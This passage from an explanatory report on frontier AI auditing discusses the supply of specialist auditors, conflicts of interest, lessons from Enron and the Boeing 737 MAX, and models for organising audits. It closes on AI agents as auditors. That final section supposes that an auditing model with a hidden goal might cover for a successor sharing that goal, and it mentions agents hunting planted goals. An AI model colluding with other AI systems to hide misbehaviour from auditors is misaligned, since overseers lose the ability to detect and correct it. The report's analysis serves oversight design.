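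An auditing body does not need a specialist to match every specialist at a developer. Financial auditors examine drug companies without employing a chemist for each of the company's chemists, and METR noticed the missing answer in Anthropic's survey by comparing the published sentence with the answers. But the case for matching specialists is strong where an error looks normal to anyone outside the specialty. Suppose that development involves ten such roles, including training data, rewards, security and interpretability. Auditing ten developers with one person for each role at each developer would take 100 auditors. If each specialist covered three developers, about 34 would be enough. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditing organisations share expertise through subcontracts and consortia, which would allow specialists to cover several developers.

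Pay makes it hard to recruit even 34 people. AI companies commonly pay experienced researchers several times what a civil servant earns, much of it in shares. Raising the salaries of 50 specialists from $250,000 to $1 million would cost a regulator an extra $37.5 million a year. A levy on developers could cover that, but a government would struggle to explain why an inspector earns more than the head of the agency. A specialist who joined from a company would also have to sell any shares in it, because the audit's result could otherwise affect their wealth.

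People already move between auditing, government and industry. *Frontier AI Auditing*'s lead author, Miles Brundage, worked at OpenAI until 2024. His co-author Dean Ball advised on the Carnegie Endowment's report about California's law, where Ziosi and colleagues note that he has since joined OpenAI. These moves give auditors knowledge they could hardly get any other way, but they also mean that an auditor may be assessing a future employer.

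Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between AI companies and auditing bodies, in either direction. Barring people who leave a company from auditing any developer for a year would keep scarce workers out of a small field. A ban on auditing only their former employer would let them audit other developers. Similarly, departing auditors could still take most jobs if they were barred only from joining companies they had recently audited. Neither rule would address the social ties between embedded auditors and company employees. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, told Krywko that giving auditors desks alongside employees was "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

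### Enron and the 737 MAX

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in December 2001 after hiding debts and overstating its profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Andersen earned about $25 million from Enron in 2000 for auditing and about $27 million for other services, so it risked losing far more than the audit fee if it was strict. Having about 100 people in Enron's offices didn't make Andersen a better auditor. When one of its accounting specialists objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained, and Andersen took him off the account.

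In 2002 Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors. It examines the largest auditing firms every year and can fine or ban them. Companies that sell shares to the public pay most of its costs through a compulsory fee. The same law banned auditors from selling most other services to the companies they audit, and required the partner in charge of each audit to step aside after five years.

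The company still chooses and pays its auditor under this system, though its board's audit committee, not its managers, must make the choice. In 2023 the oversight board's inspectors still reported serious shortcomings in 46 per cent of the audits they examined, though they deliberately choose many that look risky. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose a similar non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Such a body would need published standards to judge auditors against, and accountants had been developing theirs for decades before Enron.

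Boeing's 737 MAX shows the risk of letting a company inspect its own products. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees certify parts of an aircraft on its behalf, because it doesn't have enough engineers to check everything itself. Two 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down after a single faulty sensor gave it a wrong reading.

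An early safety analysis assumed that MCAS could move part of the tail by 0.6 degrees at a time. Boeing later raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA officials didn't learn of the change. The FAA had delegated much of the work on MCAS to Boeing. In a 2016 internal survey, 39 per cent of the Boeing employees who did such certification work reported undue pressure. The employees doing this work knew the aircraft very well, but Boeing paid their salaries and set their deadlines.

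Most AI safety testing today is even less independent, because the company's staff do it without answering to a regulator. An agency with 36 people would be tempted to approve the company's tests and check only the paperwork. The 737 MAX case suggests that it should keep enough experts to choose some tests itself, repeat a few of the company's, and find out when the product changes. AI regulators would also learn of failures less reliably than aviation regulators do, because a model's mistake may leave traces only in the company's logs, while investigators can recover a crashed plane's flight recorder.

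### Three ways to organise audits

Governments can employ the inspectors themselves, license private auditors, or rely on non-profits that companies choose to admit. The table shows how each arrangement would usually work.

| | State inspectorate | Licensed private auditors | Non-profits the company admits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The government | The company in Illinois, though a neutral body could assign one | The company |
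| Who pays? | Taxpayers, or developers through a levy | The company, directly or through a common fund | Donors, often with free computing from the company |
| Who is liable for a careless audit? | The state, which is usually hard to sue | The auditing firm, which could also lose its licence | It depends on the contract, and the public would rarely have a claim |
| Who sees the full report? | The government | The auditor and the company, plus the government under the FRONTIER Act | The auditor and usually the company |

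A state inspectorate can't lose a client by finding a problem, and it can lawfully keep a company's secrets while acting on them. Its weaknesses are low pay, slowness and exposure to political pressure. Irwin reports that most American supporters of private auditing expect government bureaucracy to be too slow, citing complaints about slow drug approvals. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* adds that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. An inspectorate whose head the president can dismiss might go easy on a company the president favours or be unusually harsh on one that criticises him.

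Licensed private auditors could pay better and grow faster, but if the company chooses and pays them, they have the same incentives as Andersen. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers could then not pick a lenient firm, so firms would gain nothing by being lenient. But the fees would be opt-in, so a company with something to hide could stay out unless Congress made them compulsory. California may also settle some of these questions, since Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to advise on embedded evaluators and on what counts as an adequate audit (Johnson, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*).

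Non-profits have no shareholders and are already doing this work, but they need the company's permission. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives unusually clear terms. For six weeks from early December 2026, Transluce will review OpenAI's tests for deception and other misbehaviour. It takes no payment, but OpenAI provides the computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI must approve each team member, though the stated grounds are security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. After the Andersen case, an auditor should want a rule that stops the company from using this power to exclude critics.

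Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It could therefore find a problem with an internal model that the public never hears about. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so, which at least tells readers where the evidence is limited.

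Liability is the least settled part of all three arrangements. Under American securities law, investors can sue an accountant who certified false figures in a share offering, unless the accountant had investigated reasonably. A similar rule for AI would give auditors a reason to be careful. But a non-profit with a $5 million budget couldn't pay for a disaster that cost $1 billion, and a large firm might protect itself by writing reports too cautious to be useful. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for auditors who work in good faith and follow established practice. The developer would have to remain liable for its own model, or it could use a clean audit to shift the blame to an auditor that couldn't pay the damages.

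Combining public and private auditing would avoid the worst incentives. A small state inspectorate could assign licensed auditors, pay them from a compulsory levy and receive every report in full. It would also need its own specialists to repeat some of the auditors' work. Representative Sara Jacobs told Irwin that she and a colleague were drafting a federal bill under which the government would do some of the auditing until there are enough private auditors. Starting this way seems more realistic than requiring dozens of audits at once from a profession that has barely begun.

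### Could AI systems do the auditing?

AI agents already do some of this work. METR relied on them to read transcripts at OpenAI, and Anthropic's agents have found planted goals in auditing games, but missed them more often than not. Brundage and colleagues suggest using AI to summarise material too sensitive for a company to share directly. If agents halved the time needed to check documents and run tests but didn't speed up the inspection of internals, the regulator with yearly inspections would need 32 auditors instead of 41. The saving is modest because inspecting internals takes most of the time.

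People would still have to check the agents. Suppose agents read 100,000 transcripts and flag 500 as suspicious. Human auditors would have to read those 500, plus a random sample of the other 99,500 to see what the agents missed. If they sampled 300 and found no problems, the rate of missed problems could still be as high as 1 per cent, or almost 1,000 transcripts. At 20 transcripts per person per day, reading all 800 would take eight person-weeks, which is two-thirds of the time allowed for testing a release. Lowering the maximum plausible rate to 0.1 per cent would require reading 3,000 of the unflagged transcripts, which would take 30 person-weeks.

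An auditing body can test the agents with less work by hiding known problems among the transcripts and counting how many the agents find. If they find 90 of 100, they probably catch between 80 and 95 per cent of similar problems, though they may do worse on kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant.

An AI model used for auditing also has to be independent. METR used OpenAI's models to investigate OpenAI, and Anthropic's models to analyse data about Anthropic. A model that shares its training with the one under audit may share its blind spots, and a model with a hidden goal might protect a successor that has the same goal. Using several models from different developers would reduce this risk, but the audited company would then have to give competitors' models access to its secrets. An inspectorate could avoid that by running models with public weights on its own machines. These models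 are some months behind the best closed ones, so the inspectorate would be using weaker models to audit stronger ones.
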